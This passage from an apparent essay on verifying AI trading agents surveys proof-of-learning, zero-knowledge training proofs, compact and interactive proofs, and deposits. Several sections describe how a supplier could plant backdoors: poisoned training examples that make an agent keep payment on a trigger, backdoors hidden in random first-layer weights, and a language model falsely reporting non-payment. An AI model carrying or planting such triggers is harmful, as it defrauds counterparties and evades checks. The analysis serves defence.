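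### Whether the record is genuine

A dishonest supplier could train a rigged network and hand over the record of an honest run, with the last few entries altered so that it ends in the rigged network's weights. The counterparty therefore needs a way to check the record against the network.

In an early method, proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves the network's parameters at intervals. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the saved states to see whether it leads from one to the next, and skips the other intervals to save computation. The method is meant for settling who owns a model and for checking that hired computers did their share of the work.

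Selective checking suits an ownership dispute much better than a sale. A thief who never trained the model has to fake most of the record. If half of 10,000 intervals are fake, 100 random checks will practically always hit one. But a supplier with an honest training run behind it needs only one false interval to slip in a backdoor, and 100 random checks miss a single interval 99% of the time. To catch it with 95% probability, the buyer would have to repeat 95% of the training. (Someone has also published an attack on proof-of-learning that uses adversarial examples; *zkDL* (2023) lists it among its references.)

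*zkDL* is about zero-knowledge proofs of training. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. If such a proof covered every training step, the verifier would catch the single false interval without seeing the supplier's data.

Even then, the proof would show only that the supplier did the computation correctly, and a supplier can do that and still cheat. In the theorem about undetectable backdoors in networks with one hidden layer, the backdoor is in the supposedly random weights of the first layer. The supplier can train the rest of the network honestly, and every step will pass the check. To prevent this, both sides could draw a random seed together, as they could for the random parts of an order, and derive every random choice in the training from it. The supplier should seal its data and training program before the draw, so that it can't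 adapt them to the seed.

The supplier could still include training examples that teach the agent to keep the money when it sees a certain phrase. If there are 1,000 such examples among a billion, a buyer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one. A program could search the whole dataset for every case in which a seller keeps the money. Even then, the buyer might not recognise the trigger, because a supplier can construct examples that teach a network to respond to a phrase without containing that phrase. If the buyer can't see the data because the supplier insisted on a zero-knowledge proof, the two sides would have to agree on such a search beforehand and include it in what the supplier proves.

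### A proof that anyone may write

If the supplier can produce a formal proof, most of this is unnecessary. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for small transformers of the kind Wu later used for his heuristic estimates. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest.

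Each proof consists of a program that computes a certified accuracy from the network's weights and a theorem that this figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The theorem therefore holds even for weights chosen by someone trying to cheat. A backdoor can lower the certified accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it above the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The simplest runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A faster one uses the fact that a network with this architecture is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The shortest proofs also use what the researchers had learned about how the networks work. A network of this kind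 gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and then copies the number it attends to most.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 4.69% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks. If a wrong answer counted as a breach, a buyer with a threshold of 1% could accept a typical network only after the brute-force proof. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation, but a buyer relying on it would reject a network that is good enough. Errors in a proof's bound always go against the supplier, whereas Wu's heuristic estimates for damaged networks erred in the supplier's favour.

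The bounds loosen so quickly because the proof assumes that small errors combine in the worst possible way. The network multiplies several matrices to compute its attention scores. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a much simpler matrix and lose little accuracy. But when they simplified each factor separately and bounded the combined error under the worst-case assumption, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. They mention settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases as one way forward, which would bring back the presumption of independence.

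A proof can also use an explanation without depending on it being true. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier receives the weights and an explanation, and must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is false. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the margin by which the right answer scores above the others in that network, and bounds how far the real network can deviate from it. Where the margin is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must be right. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, so the verifier certifies a lower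 accuracy. This method took a third of the time needed to check every input, and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Later work has moved to larger networks, but not with guarantees for a whole one. Earlier compact proofs had to be written by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic method and tries it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method describes all the layers with a single list of features, and bounds the error one layer at a time:

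error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. With K = 3, an error grows up to 59,049-fold over ten layers. The method gave a meaningful bound for single layers of one type and none for the full model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar limit with the 2019 language model GPT-2. They certify how far a more readable substitute for a layer can differ from the original when someone swaps words in a sentence for synonyms. They have to do this one layer at a time because the verification software does not yet scale to the full model.

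A proof may be easier if the network is designed for it. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) adds a small component to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads statements about who is whose parent, and the component works out who is whose ancestor. After training on at most 16 statements at a time, the component answered every question correctly for collections of 1,000, while the language model alone got 44% right. The component passes on only the results of comparisons between counts, never continuous values, so two finite checks on its weights can determine whether it is correct for inputs of every size. All 23 components that had learned their tasks passed, and the proof assistant Lean confirmed nine of the proofs.

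These proofs assume that the language model has read the statements correctly. Mohsenvand measured how accurately it reads them but did not prove that it reads them correctly. In a trading agent built this way, a proof might guarantee delivery whenever the records show a payment. The supplier could then move the trigger into the language model, which would falsely report that no payment had arrived for one particular order.

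If the supplier influences the order, the buyer needs a proof that no permitted input leads to a breach. A proof of high accuracy is not enough, because a network with a proven accuracy of 99.92% still fails on about 13,000 of its 16.8 million inputs, and the supplier may know which ones.

### Proofs by question and answer

A written proof has to convince the counterparty on its own. In an interactive proof, the counterparty can ask questions, and because it picks them at random, the supplier can't prepare for them. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier with limited computing power decides whether to accept it. Two conditions have to hold:

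- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

In principle, a supplier could use such a proof to establish its agent's exact breach probability. The sum-check protocol, a standard method in complexity theory, shows how. Suppose an order has only two bits, x₁ and x₂, and the agent breaches only when both are 1. The product x₁x₂ is then 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and its sum over the four possible orders is 1. Suppose also that the supplier falsely claims the sum is 0. Both sides calculate modulo a large prime p.

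The buyer asks for the sum over x₂ alone, as a formula in x₁. The true formula is x₁, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. Sending it would expose the lie, so the supplier has to send a different straight line, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0. The buyer then picks a random number r₁ and substitutes it for x₁. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the supplier's formula is also wrong at r₁, except with probability 1/p. Repeating the step for x₂ leaves a claim about r₁ × r₂, which the buyer can check by multiplying. The lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/p, which is about one in a billion for a prime p near two billion.

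A real network needs a more elaborate protocol that also checks the arithmetic inside the network, but the buyer's work remains manageable. The buyer can check more than it could with a written proof because it asks random questions and accepts a small chance of error, so the protocol is consistent with the belief that NP and coNP differ. The supplier, however, has to run the network on every possible order. For 40-bit orders, that is about a trillion runs, which a large supplier might manage, but for 1,000-bit orders it is infeasible. The protocol could therefore be practical for agents that only read short forms, and it would prevent every deception about the network's behaviour on those forms.

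Proving that a single answer is correct takes much less work. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 can answer 12 and add that 12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84. The verifier checks that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. No wrong answer can pass both checks, because any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide the right-hand side, and so cannot be larger than the answer.

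In the guarantee that Amit and colleagues define, a self-proving model succeeds with high probability on a random input, while the verifier's soundness holds for every input and against every model. Even if the supplier had chosen a particular used machine to trigger a false grade, the grading agent could not prove that grade, and the buyer would refuse to pay. The supplier can still make the agent fail to prove correct grades, in which case the buyer misses a deal but loses no money.

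The hard part is writing the verifier. A sound gearbox has no simple mathematical definition, as a common divisor does, and no calculation can make up for a false inspection report. Hammond and Adam-Day study verifiers that learn their task from labelled examples. They point out that training usually minimises the average error, which can produce a verifier that is right in most cases but that a prover can still fool in some. They would prefer to minimise the worst-case error, though a finite set of examples can only approximate that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human checkers make mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out each check exactly. A buyer who misreads one result in a thousand therefore gains little from a soundness error of one in a billion.

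Some proofs cover average conduct. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), a prover supplies a prediction rule and the verifier checks that its error rate is within ε of the best achievable in some class of rules. Even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small probability δ of passing off a worse rule. But the best rule in the class may itself be poor, and an average is weak evidence about an order that the supplier has picked. A buyer who mainly wants an average breach rate can get it from the 3/n rule.

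None of the proofs about single answers fits the original sale, where the buyer pays first and the agent acts later, because the agent could prove that "deliver" is the right decision for this order and then do something else. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes attaching a checkable proof to each action before it can take effect, so no one has to read the network.

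### A deposit

The counterparty can also change what a mistake costs. Suppose the supplier leaves a deposit d with a neutral party, which pays it to the counterparty if the agent breaches. The counterparty then loses l − d from a breach instead of l, and on average relying on the promise brings

(1 − p)g − p(l − d).

As long as d is below l, this is positive when

p < g/(g + l − d).

With g = 1, l = 99 and no deposit, the threshold was 1%. A deposit of 90 raises it to 10%. When the loss is very large, the deposit has to cover nearly all of it to bring the threshold to a comfortable level. If l is 999,999, a deposit of 900,000 raises the threshold only from one in a million to one in 100,000, and reaching 1% takes a deposit of 999,900.

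A deposit may also make fraud less likely, since a supplier that would gain less than d by cheating has no financial reason to do it. This holds whether or not anyone understands the network. But someone has to establish that a breach took place, and a buyer who has received the goods might deny receiving them to collect the deposit. If d were larger than l + g, the buyer would be better off after a breach than after delivery, and might try to provoke one.

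Honest suppliers pay for the arrangement too. When d is 90, a supplier whose agent loses one parcel in every thousand sales expects to forfeit 0.09 per sale. If the agent fails once in a hundred sales, the supplier expects to forfeit 0.9 per sale, almost as much as the buyer gains from a delivery. The supplier therefore benefits most from a good estimate of the breach probability, because it has to decide whether it can afford the deposit. As Ciliberto and colleagues remark, compensation cannot undo every harm, so a deposit is of limited use to a buyer who could not survive the breach.

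When money can make up for the loss, a deposit means the counterparty needs to know much less about the network. With d = 90, about 30 clean test sales bound the breach probability at the threshold, compared with 300 without a deposit. The buyer who put the chance of fraud at 2% had to decline without a deposit, but with one expects to gain 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80. An explanation that lowered the 2% to 0.5% would have changed the buyer's decision without the deposit, but the buyer now accepts at either estimate.
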